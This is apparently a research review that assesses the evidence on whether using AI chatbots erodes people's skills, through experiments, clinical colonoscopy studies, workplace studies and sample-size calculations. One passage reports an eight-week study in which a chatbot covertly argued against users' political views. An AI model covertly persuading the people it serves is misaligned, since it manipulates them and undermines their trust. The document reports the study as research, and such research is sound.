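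Everyone returns for a delayed test days or weeks later. Trainees who were only annoyed at losing the AI should no longer be annoyed by then, but those who learned less should still be behind.

A gap between the groups could mean that the AI group lost skill or only that it improved less than the controls. Researchers can tell which happened by giving participants a pretest as hard as the final test, or by adding a third group that spends the practice time on something unrelated.

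### Three experiments on fractions and reading

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, from sums such as 3/5 + 1/4 up to three-step problems. For the first 12 problems, 191 of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared, and everyone tried the same final three problems. The AI group knew that the AI would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones.

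On average, the AI group solved 57% of the final problems and the control group solved 73%. The AI group also skipped more of them, 20% against 11%.

To turn the gap in solving into an effect size, divide it by the spread of individual scores. The standard deviation was 0.41 in the AI group and 0.34 in the control group. Combining the two, with more weight for the larger group, gives:

√[(184 × 0.41² + 121 × 0.34²) / 305] ≈ 0.38

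The effect size is therefore (0.57 − 0.73) / 0.38, or about −0.42. On average, the AI group solved about half a problem fewer out of three.

However, Liu and colleagues' exclusions probably inflated this gap. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. A control participant who couldn't do fractions would be dropped under the second rule, but someone equally weak in the AI group could pass by copying GPT-5's answers. As a result, they removed 41 of the 163 controls (25%) but only 6 of the 191 people with AI (3%). Random assignment had made the groups alike, but the exclusions removed most of the weakest people from the control group and left similar people in the AI group.

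Unequal exclusions could account for most of the result, even if nobody intended them to. As a rough calculation, suppose all 47 excluded people are put back and would have solved 10% of the final problems on average. The control average becomes (122 × 0.73 + 41 × 0.10) / 163, or 57%, and the AI average becomes (185 × 0.57 + 6 × 0.10) / 191, or 56%, so the gap almost vanishes. If the excluded people would have solved 30%, the gap is 6 points. The 10% and 30% figures are guesses, and some of the excluded people may have been good at fractions but failed the attention check.

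Liu and colleagues ran a second, larger experiment to address this problem. All 667 participants began with three easy fraction problems without AI, and the researchers excluded people who failed the attention check or got all three wrong. This removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the controls. During practice, the controls had a sidebar showing worked solutions that both groups had already seen, and they lost it when the AI group lost GPT-5.

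The gap was much smaller this time. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the controls 77%, a difference of about one problem for every five or six people. The standard deviations were 0.36 and 0.32, or 0.34 combined. These rounded figures give an effect size of about −0.18; the paper reports −0.19. The plausible range is −0.36 to −0.03, so the true effect could be moderate or close to zero.

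The AI group skipped 10% of the final problems and the control group skipped 7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. If AI had no effect on skipping, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. The evidence that AI reduces persistence therefore comes mainly from the other two experiments, which were smaller and had weaker controls.

Even in the second experiment, only the controls received advice to use pen and paper and take their time. This may matter because someone who had spent ten minutes typing questions to a chatbot may have had no paper ready when they lost access to it.

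The controls had also practised more, which is a reason to be careful with the word "hurts" in the paper's title. One of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared during practice. Control participants had solved it a few minutes earlier or seen the solution after getting it wrong, while people in the AI group might only have copied an answer. Missing that practice is a real disadvantage of using AI. But without a third group that did no practice, the experiment can't show whether AI made people worse at fractions or they just missed a warm-up.

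### Why answer-seekers can't be compared with hint-seekers

At the end of the second experiment, the AI group reported how they had used GPT-5. The 189 people who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and the 82 who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. This difference does not by itself establish that asking for hints protects people from harm.

The remaining 37 people show why this doesn't follow. They said they hadn't used the AI at all, so they had practised unaided, much like the controls. If the way people practised explained the results, they should have scored about the same as the controls, who solved 77%, but they solved 89%. The most likely explanation is that people who choose not to use an available AI are better at fractions, or more determined, than people who use it.

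The same could be true of people who ask for hints. Liu and colleagues found no significant differences between these groups at the start, but a pretest of three easy problems is too crude to rule out such differences. They acknowledge that the comparison is not necessarily causal. To test whether hints protect people, they would have to assign some participants to an AI that gives only hints.

### The reading experiment

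In the third experiment, 201 people answered multiple-choice questions about pairs of short texts, similar to those in the SAT, an American college admissions test. 168 people remained after exclusions. The AI group answered 76% of the three final questions correctly and the controls 89%, an effect size of −0.42. The AI group skipped 8% of the questions and the controls 1%. Liu and colleagues also counted an answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in that time.

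This result suggests that the effect isn't limited to arithmetic, but the groups were less comparable than in the second experiment. During practice, the controls had a panel of reading tips that the AI group did not have, such as reading the question first and eliminating wrong answers. The tips may have helped the controls in the final test.

A skipped question counts as unsolved, so skipping could explain up to about half of the gap in each experiment. In the reading test, it could explain 7 of the 13 points. The rest of the gap came from people who answered incorrectly.

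### Harm at a school, in programming and on a business course

A school trial of similar size preceded the trials that Liu and colleagues describe as the first large-scale causal evidence that AI leaves people worse at working alone. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues worked with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023 (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and pupils practised on problems, then sat a closed-book exam on similar ones. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades, so they had more at stake than the participants in Liu and colleagues' trials.

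The researchers assigned each class to practise with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a version instructed to give hints but not the answer, or only their books and notes. The school had placed pupils in these classes at random, so the three groups should have been similar.

The ordinary chatbot raised practice marks by 48%, and the hint-giving version by 127%. In the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used books, while those who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as the book group. The book group averaged 32 marks out of 100, so the 17% difference was about 5 marks. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports a standard deviation of about 28 marks, which makes the effect size about −0.19, the same as in Liu and colleagues' second experiment.

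The researchers conclude that copying from the chatbot did pupils more harm than its errors did. When they asked it for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. On problems that it always got right, the estimated loss was still 3.5 marks, which gives their conclusion some support, although the margin of error included zero. Liu and colleagues' experiments also support it, because their participants did worse after using an AI that already had the correct answers.

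Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less. Those who had used the hint-giving version thought it had improved their exam performance, although it hadn't.

Experiments on learning something new have found larger effects. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a code library that none of them had used before. Half had access to GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, an effect size of −0.74, and didn't finish the tasks significantly faster.

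The controls learned more even though 4 of the 26 ran out of time on the second task, while everyone in the AI group finished both. The controls also ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably explains why the groups differed most on questions about finding faults in code.

Small experiments give imprecise results. The main study had 26 people in each group, so the true effect could be anywhere from about −0.2 to −1.3. An earlier pilot with 20 people found an effect of −1.7, more than twice the main study's estimate.

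Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping their control group from using AI. In their first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work alone used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. They solved this by moving to another recruitment platform and recording participants' screens. Liu and colleagues only asked people not to use outside help. If the control group cheated during practice, or the AI group cheated during the test, the groups would be more alike, so their experiments may have missed some of the harm.

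From the recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using AI. The highest quiz average, 86%, came from people who had the AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the result. Only two people did this, and they chose the method themselves, so their average is weak evidence that it would help anyone else.

Barcaui, in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), waited much longer before testing people. He gave 120 business students in Brazil two weeks to prepare a presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence, and randomly assigned them to use either ChatGPT or conventional sources such as textbooks and web searches. About 45 days later, 85 of them took a surprise test. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% of the questions right, and the other group got 68.5%. The effect size was −0.68, with a plausible range from −0.24 to −1.12.

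An effect that remains after six weeks can't be frustration at losing a chatbot. However, the ChatGPT group studied for an average of 3.2 hours and the others for 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap fell from 11 points to 6.5. Saving time is one of the main reasons people use ChatGPT, so the full gap is a fair measure of what happened to these students. The adjusted figure is a better guide to how much students learn from an hour of study with ChatGPT, though students who choose to study longer may differ in other ways.

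Barcaui did not test students straight after the presentations, so it is unclear whether the ChatGPT group learned less or forgot faster. Barcaui's graph shows the ChatGPT group forgetting faster, but only because it starts both groups at 100%. The later test also covered all the topics, including ones that a student may only have heard classmates present. Barcaui did not check whether the other group had avoided AI.

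### Experiments that found no loss, or a gain

The most recent of these experiments found little or no harm. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved puzzles in which they put six objects in order by following logical rules. They worked alone at first. For the next 20 minutes, two of the three groups could ask a simulated AI for the position of one object at a time, for a small deduction in points. Everyone then worked alone again. Participants earned money for each puzzle they solved, so they had a reason to keep trying throughout.

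After the AI was removed, the three groups were equally accurate. The number of objects placed correctly per minute, which combines speed and accuracy, rose by 1.95 in the group that never had AI and by 1.32 in the group that had the cheapest access to it. Chance would produce a gap that large in this direction about one time in ten, which is weak evidence by the usual standards. The cheap-AI group took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than the group that never had AI, but people who paid more for the AI were slightly faster than those who never had it, so there is no simple pattern.

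The paper's abstract sounds more negative, stating that people who requested AI did worse afterwards. That comparison is between 49 people who asked for help and 75 who didn't, 33 of whom could have. It has the same problem as comparing answer-seekers with hint-seekers, because people who found the puzzles hard had more reason to ask. The experiment may also have involved too little AI help to do much harm. Even the group with cheap AI made fewer than seven requests each, and each request revealed only one of the six positions.

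Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found that an AI tutor improved students' learning. They gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook. Some had only the text, some could also question an AI tutor throughout, and some got the tutor only after ten minutes of reading. All then took a supervised test without the text or the tutor, and earned 25 cents for each correct answer.

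Students with the tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those without it. Those who had the tutor throughout gained 0.34 standard deviations over the control group, while those who read alone first had a smaller gain that was not statistically significant. Fischer and colleagues had expected the students who read alone first to do best.

The difference in tasks probably explains much of the contrast with the fraction experiments. A pupil with 12 problems to solve can let a chatbot solve them and miss the practice. The students in Berlin had to understand a text, which the tutor could explain, but it couldn't do their work for them. The comparison may also have made the tutor look more effective than it was. The control group couldn't take notes, highlight passages or finish early, and rereading seven pages for 25 minutes is not a very good way to study.

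An earlier trial, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people mathematics problems with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Learning gains were 17% with ChatGPT's help and under 2% with no help. As in Berlin, the AI was meant to help people learn the material.

The table compares these experiments. Negative numbers mean that people who had used AI did worse without it than the control group did.

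| Experiment | People tested | Reward for correct answers | When the unaided test took place | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, first experiment | 307 | No | Immediately | −0.42 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, second experiment | 585 | No | Immediately | −0.19 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 | No | Immediately | −0.42 |
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Nearly 1,000 in all three groups | School grades | Same session | −0.19 |
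| Bastani and colleagues, hint-giving chatbot | As above | School grades | Same session | −0.01 |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | No | Immediately | −0.74 |
| Barcaui | 85 | No | After 45 days | −0.68 |
| Wu and colleagues | 124 | Money | Same session | No difference in accuracy |
| Fischer and colleagues | 334 | Money | Immediately | +0.23 |

The largest losses come from the two smallest experiments. This may be because learning something new suffers more than practising something familiar, or it may be a statistical effect. With 26 people in each group, a result has to reach about 0.56 to count as significant. If the true effect were 0.2, it would reach that threshold only when chance exaggerated it almost threefold, and researchers are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. For ordinary chatbots used on practice problems, the safest estimate is about −0.2, from the two largest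 comparisons.

### How few studies can test cause and effect

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University published a review that shows how rare such experiments are. They maintain a collection of research on AI in education, which held 1,686 papers at the end of June. They judged that 52 of these, about 3%, provided strong evidence of cause and effect.

Many of the other papers were surveys, descriptions or reviews, which were not designed to test cause and effect. The latest update is a better guide to quality. The researchers examined 868 papers for it, of which 201 were randomised trials or studies designed to imitate one, and only 32 passed. A language model did the first round of screening, so it may have rejected some good studies before anybody read them.

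A study can qualify as causal evidence without its result being convincing. Walker and colleagues count both Barcaui's experiment and Kosmyna and colleagues' small essay-writing study as causal evidence, though both have weaknesses.

Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help people learn when they use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, although neither use has consistent effects. Several trials of AI tutors and hint systems found no benefit over ordinary study materials. In other trials, college students who used general chatbots to learn an unfamiliar subject did better on tests they took without AI.

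The distinction between understanding and producing is sensible, and it fits the contrast between the Turkish pupils and the Berlin students. But it is easier to apply once the results are known. Walker and colleagues classed Barcaui's experiment as producing work because the students made presentations. Those students could also ask ChatGPT to explain concepts, and Barcaui describes ChatGPT as a study aid. If the students had remembered more, a reviewer could have classed the same experiment as understanding. To test the distinction properly, researchers would have to assign people to one use or the other in advance.

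### What short experiments can't show

In most of these experiments, people used AI for less than an hour, which is too short to detect deskilling. The experiments can show that people learned less from a practice session, or that they were less willing to try just after it.

Researchers also can't work out the effect of a year's use by multiplying the effect of one session. If every ten-minute session lowered the share of fraction problems people solved by 6 percentage points, someone who started at 77% would solve none after 13 sessions, which plainly doesn't happen to everyone who uses a chatbot for a fortnight. The loss might level off, disappear overnight or build up only in people who never practise alone. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects accumulate or fade.

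Their participants also had little reason to try hard, because their pay did not depend on correct answers. A lack of reward can't explain the whole loss in unaided performance, because Bastani and colleagues also found a loss among pupils who were working for grades. It is a stronger objection to the evidence on persistence. Of the experiments in the table, only those by Liu and colleagues counted skipped problems, and people who skip a problem when they gain nothing by solving it might persist if their grade or job depended on it.

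Frustration is another possible cause, since people who have watched an AI solve 11 problems in seconds may resent having to solve the twelfth themselves. Liu and colleagues tried to account for this by also taking a sidebar away from the control group, but losing three worked examples is much less annoying than losing GPT-5. The Turkish pupils had less reason to be surprised, because every session ended with an exam.

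A delayed test would help rule out frustration, but few researchers have run one. Walker and colleagues mention follow-ups three days to a week later, some of which found that gains from AI had lasted. They found no evidence on whether gains last longer. Barcaui's 45-day delay is the longest in the table, and 35 of the 120 students did not return for the test.

Controlled experiments also differ greatly from everyday use. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure whether people acquire a skill, but not at the scale at which people use AI.

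One study that Walker and colleagues describe avoids part of this problem. It used data from an online mathematics platform, where students could paste text-only problems into a chatbot more easily than problems with graphs. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems, and they did worse on the text problems relative to the graph problems in supervised tests. This is what one would expect if students were using AI to skip practice, and it happened in ordinary coursework where nobody had assigned them a chatbot. But the researchers inferred AI use from how long students spent on each problem, so they couldn't tell which students had used it or how much.

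## Following users for months or years

If AI weakens skills gradually, researchers have to follow its users for months or years to detect the change. We found no published randomised trial that gives people a chatbot for a year and then tests what they can do without it. Existing longer-term studies cover doctors, students and volunteers talking to chatbots, but most are either fairly short or lack a proper comparison group.

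### Five designs and what each assumes

Imagine an accountancy firm with 1,000 trainees that wants to know whether an AI assistant is stopping them from learning to read a balance sheet. In a long randomised trial, the firm would give the assistant to a random half of them for a year, then test everyone without AI. It could attribute a large gap in scores to the AI only if most trainees followed their group's rule and those who quit were similar in both groups. Both conditions are much harder to meet over a year than over an afternoon.

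A firm that can't forbid AI could run an encouragement trial. All trainees may use the assistant, but a random half get a free subscription and weekly reminders. Suppose that 80% of the encouraged trainees use it regularly, compared with 50% of the others, and that the encouraged half score 0.06 standard deviations lower on the final test. Encouragement changed the behaviour of only 30% of trainees, so their scores fell by an average of 0.06 / 0.30, or 0.20 standard deviations. This calculation assumes that the encouragement affects scores only by increasing AI use, and that it doesn't put anyone off using the assistant. Detecting a difference of 0.06 would also take about 4,400 people in each half.

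Many firms introduce software one office at a time, in a staggered rollout. Researchers can then compare offices that already have the AI with offices still waiting for it. The comparison assumes that, without AI, all the offices would have changed in the same way. If managers send the AI to the busiest offices first, a fall in skill there might come from overwork. Choosing the order by lottery solves this problem, but the comparison still ends when the last office gets the AI.

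An outage or a ban takes AI away from everyone, including people who would never have volunteered to give it up. If offices that relied heavily on AI struggle more without it than offices that hardly used it, researchers have something close to a withdrawal test. But an accountant may be slow during an outage only because her templates are stored in the AI tool. To show that she has lost a skill, researchers would also need to know how well she worked before she had AI. A ban lasts longer than an outage, but people can get around it by using AI on their own phones.

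In a panel study, researchers test the same trainees every few months, record how much AI they use, and check whether the trainees who increased their use the most improved the least. Comparing each trainee with their own earlier scores controls for stable differences, such as a lifelong dislike of effort, but not for things that change along with AI use. For example, a trainee with a new baby may start using AI and sleeping badly in the same month, and researchers could mistake the effects of poor sleep for those of AI.

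### The colonoscopy study

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, of a workplace rollout in which no workplace had to wait for the AI. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined the work of 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

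In late 2021, the clinics began using AI that marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. It switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors did some colonoscopies with it and some without. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each clinic after the AI arrived because the doctors were still getting used to it.

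The doctors' unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5, was about a fifth of the starting rate. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

The main weakness is the lack of a control group. All four clinics introduced the AI within three weeks of one another, so there were no similar clinics without it for comparison. If detection at such clinics had fallen from 28% to 24% over the same winter, for example, the AI would explain only about 2 points of the 6-point drop. Switching by date doesn't solve this, because it only made the AI and non-AI patients after the change comparable with each other, not with patients from before it.

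Patients were slightly younger after the AI arrived, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and 45% were men, up from 38%. Older people and men have more adenomas, so the change in age should lower detection and the change in sex should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both and still found a fall. They also found drops of 7 to 8 points within three separate groups, women under 60, women over 60 and men under 60, so the mix of ages and sexes can't explain much of the result.

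Other differences between patients might explain the result. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. This is hard to check because the records don't give the reason for the colonoscopy in more than a third of cases.

The detection rate with AI adds to this doubt. After the change, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. In randomised trials, AI has raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. If the doctors had become worse only at working alone, their rate with AI should arguably have been at least as high as their earlier rate without it. One explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would lower the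 rates both with and without AI. Another is that the doctors had become less attentive whether or not they were using AI, and the AI only partly made up for it. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards a third explanation, that earlier trials overestimated AI's benefit because the doctors in their control groups had also been deskilled.

Workload is another possible cause. Colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the second three. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. But these figures count only diagnostic colonoscopies, so total workload may have risen much less if doctors did them in time previously spent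 on screening. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each inspection took, which would have helped settle the matter.

Osmani also doubted that somebody with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. A doctor used to waiting for a marker on the screen may search less carefully on days when there isn't one. That would still harm patients, but the doctor might be back to her usual standard within a week of deciding to look properly.

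The journal later published several letters about the study. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. In a reply printed with the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors call their own study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for controlled trials to test whether the effect is real.

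### Studies in Norway and Japan

A Norwegian team has since looked for a lasting loss and not found one. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Such polyps are quicker to record than adenomas because they need no laboratory analysis.

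The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of patients before they had AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after they lost it. These differences could be due to chance. The figures are also compatible with a moderate loss, of up to about 5 points, but not with one as large in relative terms as the Polish loss.

However, AI made no measurable difference to these doctors even while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them disliked the tool, particularly its sound signal. Doctors who never relied on the AI would not have done worse once it was removed.

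The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell back to 36.3% without it. After allowing for differences between the doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last figures. But these doctors were still learning, and an average of about 17 months separated their unaided colonoscopies at the start and end. If they would normally have improved over that time, the lack of significant change could mean they missed some learning. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

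Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. They suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. This would reconcile the two studies, but a change in the Polish patients would too.

*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a larger study in Japan, in which 53 doctors performed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. Doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving in their unaided work, and the others showed no significant change. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team suggest that doctors may have learned from the AI and applied the skill when working without it. They accept that this is hard to establish, because the same doctors worked both with and without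 AI throughout. Three years of ordinary experience could have produced the same improvement.

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), a review of new ways to detect the disease, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. The Polish result justifies running a controlled trial, but it does not yet give us good reason to believe that AI makes experienced doctors worse.

### Students over six months and cancer specialists over a year

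Two other long-run studies sound closer to ordinary AI use. The first, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026), surveyed students and staff at a German technical university three times over about six months. The share who used AI every day rose from 52% to 96%. Participants also tried four mathematical problems, ranging from a simple percentage to an optimisation task. On the easiest problem, 95.2% answered correctly, compared with 47.8% on the hardest.

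The drop in scores reflects harder problems, not a decline over time. The participants could also use ChatGPT on the problems, so their scores don't measure unaided skill. The percentages for the first three problems are consistent with a group of 21 people and the percentage for the last with a group of 23, so they may not describe the same people.

The rise in daily use is uncertain too. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and some people left or joined between them. Enthusiasts may have been more willing to take part in the last one. Hümmer and colleagues describe their work as a pilot. They had no control group, ran no statistical tests and say their results can't establish cause and effect.

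*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of 42 people at a North American hospital group that had begun using AI to plan radiation treatment. The participants were doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, who design the plans that aim radiation at a tumour. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which they watched people think aloud as they worked. Denton and colleagues' paper on alignment myopia cites the study as empirical evidence that a year of AI use gradually eroded expertise.

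Planning became 15% faster, but after a few months some staff began to worry. "My intuition is rusting," said one senior doctor. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower or less skilled at planning by hand. The researchers also saw changes in behaviour. One dosimetrist who used to make three or four candidate plans now often stopped after one or two, because the AI's plans looked good enough.

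Nearly all the evidence that skills declined is self-reported. The exception is an informal workshop exercise in which "a couple of" dosimetrists made a plan without AI. Ehsan and colleagues report that it took them longer than it used to, but give no times. The participants had also spent months discussing with the researchers how AI might be eroding their expertise, which could have made them more likely to notice signs of it.

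The study gives much stronger evidence of how deskilling might happen than of whether it did. It also describes a weekly bet that could be adapted to measure deskilling. One physicist had colleagues try to predict the AI's plan before seeing it, and the closest won a coffee. If a hospital kept those predictions for a year and had independent experts score them, it would have a low-cost record of whether people's judgement was changing.

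### Trials that have lasted for weeks

Large randomised trials have already lasted a month or two, though they measured feelings and opinions. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by researchers at OpenAI and MIT. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

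None of these assignments had a significant effect. With about 327 people in each of the three text and voice groups, the trial would probably have detected a difference of 0.22 standard deviations or more but could easily have missed a smaller one. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial couldn't show whether using one at all made people lonelier.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a study twice as long, with 3,160 participants. The chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The two treatments differed in openness as well as length, so the comparison doesn't prove that longer exposure has less effect, but it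 is another reason not to predict long-run effects by multiplying the effect of one session.

Adding a reasoning test at the start and end of such a trial would cost little compared with recruiting 3,000 people. But researchers would need to measure more than twice to learn how an effect develops. *A Structured Survey of Longitudinal Studies on Social AI Companions* (Pi et al., 2026) reviewed 17 studies and found that most compared only the beginning with the end, while few tracked how users changed in between. A single final test can't distinguish a loss that levels off after the first week from one that is still growing in the sixth month, which would be much more worrying.

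### What goes wrong in long studies

Self-selection can still bias comparisons within a randomised trial. Fang and colleagues found that participants who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. Random assignment doesn't protect this comparison, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. A lonely month, for example, may lead someone to use it more. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing the groups as originally assigned, regardless of how much each person used AI.

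In a long trial, many people in the control group will also use AI. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) allowed for this in its design. For five weeks, the researchers asked 89 people to talk to an AI about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others used AI as usual. Each week, the researchers checked a random sample of accounts and contacted people who weren't taking part properly. Such checks work for a group that is supposed to use AI, but they can't show whether people in a no-AI group are using it on their own phones.

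Some people refuse to work without AI, which can skew studies of its effects. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described this problem in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). In its trial, programmers listed tasks they planned to do, and a computer randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR concluded that its results probably understated how much AI speeds people up.

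A study of deskilling would have a similar problem, since the people who depend on AI most are the most likely to refuse to go without it. The remaining volunteers would make AI look safer than it is. More people will probably agree to a one-hour test without AI than to a year without it, so researchers may do better to vary how people use AI, for instance by giving half of them a version that offers hints before answers.

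Dropout can make AI appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose half the trainees in each group would score 80 on the final test and half would score 60, so both groups average 70. Without AI, the weaker trainees find the work exhausting, and 30 of the 50 in a control group of 100 quit. The remaining 70 people average 74, so AI appears to have lowered the other group's average by 4 points. About a quarter of Chandra and colleagues' participants dropped out in five weeks. The researchers had decided against holding back a large payment until the end, because they thought it fairer to pay people for each part they completed. In AISI's four-week trial, 89% of participants stayed.

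People get better at a test by taking it repeatedly, which can hide a decline. A control group that takes the same tests will improve in the same way, so researchers can still compare the groups. They can also write several versions of equal difficulty and give them to participants in different orders. But every test without AI is also a practice session. One of the cancer specialists deliberately made a plan without AI each week to stay sharp. A monthly test may prevent the loss researchers hope to measure, so it makes sense to test some participants only at the end.

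Researchers also need to know how much people use AI, and people are poor at remembering this. Chandra and colleagues gave participants accounts that the research team could read, which is more reliable than asking them. But people may behave differently when they know someone is reading, and the records leave out any other AI they use. Counting messages can also miss important changes in how people use AI. Ru gives the example of a person who is misled by a serious AI error and afterwards uses AI just as often, but checks every answer against its sources. To notice this, researchers would have to read a sample of the conversations and record what the person delegated to the AI.

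The AI may change during the study. Pedersen and colleagues used one version of their colonoscopy software throughout a study that lasted more than three years. A chatbot company may replace its model several times in that period, and each new model may affect people differently. One of the physicists in Ehsan and colleagues' study said that older, clunkier AI had kept the team thinking, while the new system made relying on it effortless. Researchers could give everyone an open-weight model that never changes, but participants would soon want something better. Researchers could instead let the model change, record the dates of the changes, and treat the result as the effect of having an up-to-date assistant, which policymakers may find more useful.

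### How many people a study needs

Several of these failures make an effect harder to detect, and a larger study can partly compensate. Suppose researchers want to detect an effect size of 0.20, about what the two largest comparisons in short experiments with ordinary chatbots found. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The number of people they need in each group is:

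2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.20² ≈ 393

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

This assumes that everybody in one group uses AI and nobody in the other does. If 90% of the AI group and 20% of the control group use it, their use differs by only 70 percentage points, and the expected gap between the groups shrinks to 0.70 × 0.20, or 0.14. Putting 0.14 into the formula roughly doubles the number of participants needed. If researchers expect 30% of participants to drop out, they have to divide that number by 0.70 to get the number to recruit.

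| Conditions | Gap between groups | People to recruit per group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps to their assignment and stays | 0.20 | 393 |
| AI use differs by 70 points | 0.14 | About 800 |
| AI use differs by 70 points and 30% drop out | 0.14 | About 1,145 |

The total for both groups is about 2,290, which is fewer than Velez and colleagues had for eight weeks. Recruiting more people makes up for the number who drop out, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises when different kinds of people leave each group.

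A good pretest can save a lot of money by reducing the number of participants a study needs. If scores at the start have a correlation of 0.7 with scores at the end, adjusting for them removes about half of the unexplained variation, so a study that needed 1,145 people per group would need roughly 580. Assigning whole school classes instead of individual pupils increases the number needed, because pupils who share a teacher tend to get similar results. With classes of 25 and a typical degree of similarity (an intraclass correlation of 0.1), researchers would need 3.4 times as many pupils.

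The number of people needed also depends on the smallest loss researchers want to detect. Halving that loss quadruples the number, so a study that could reliably detect a loss of 0.10 under the same conditions would need nearly 4,600 people in each group.

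## Testing the model's behaviour with simulated users

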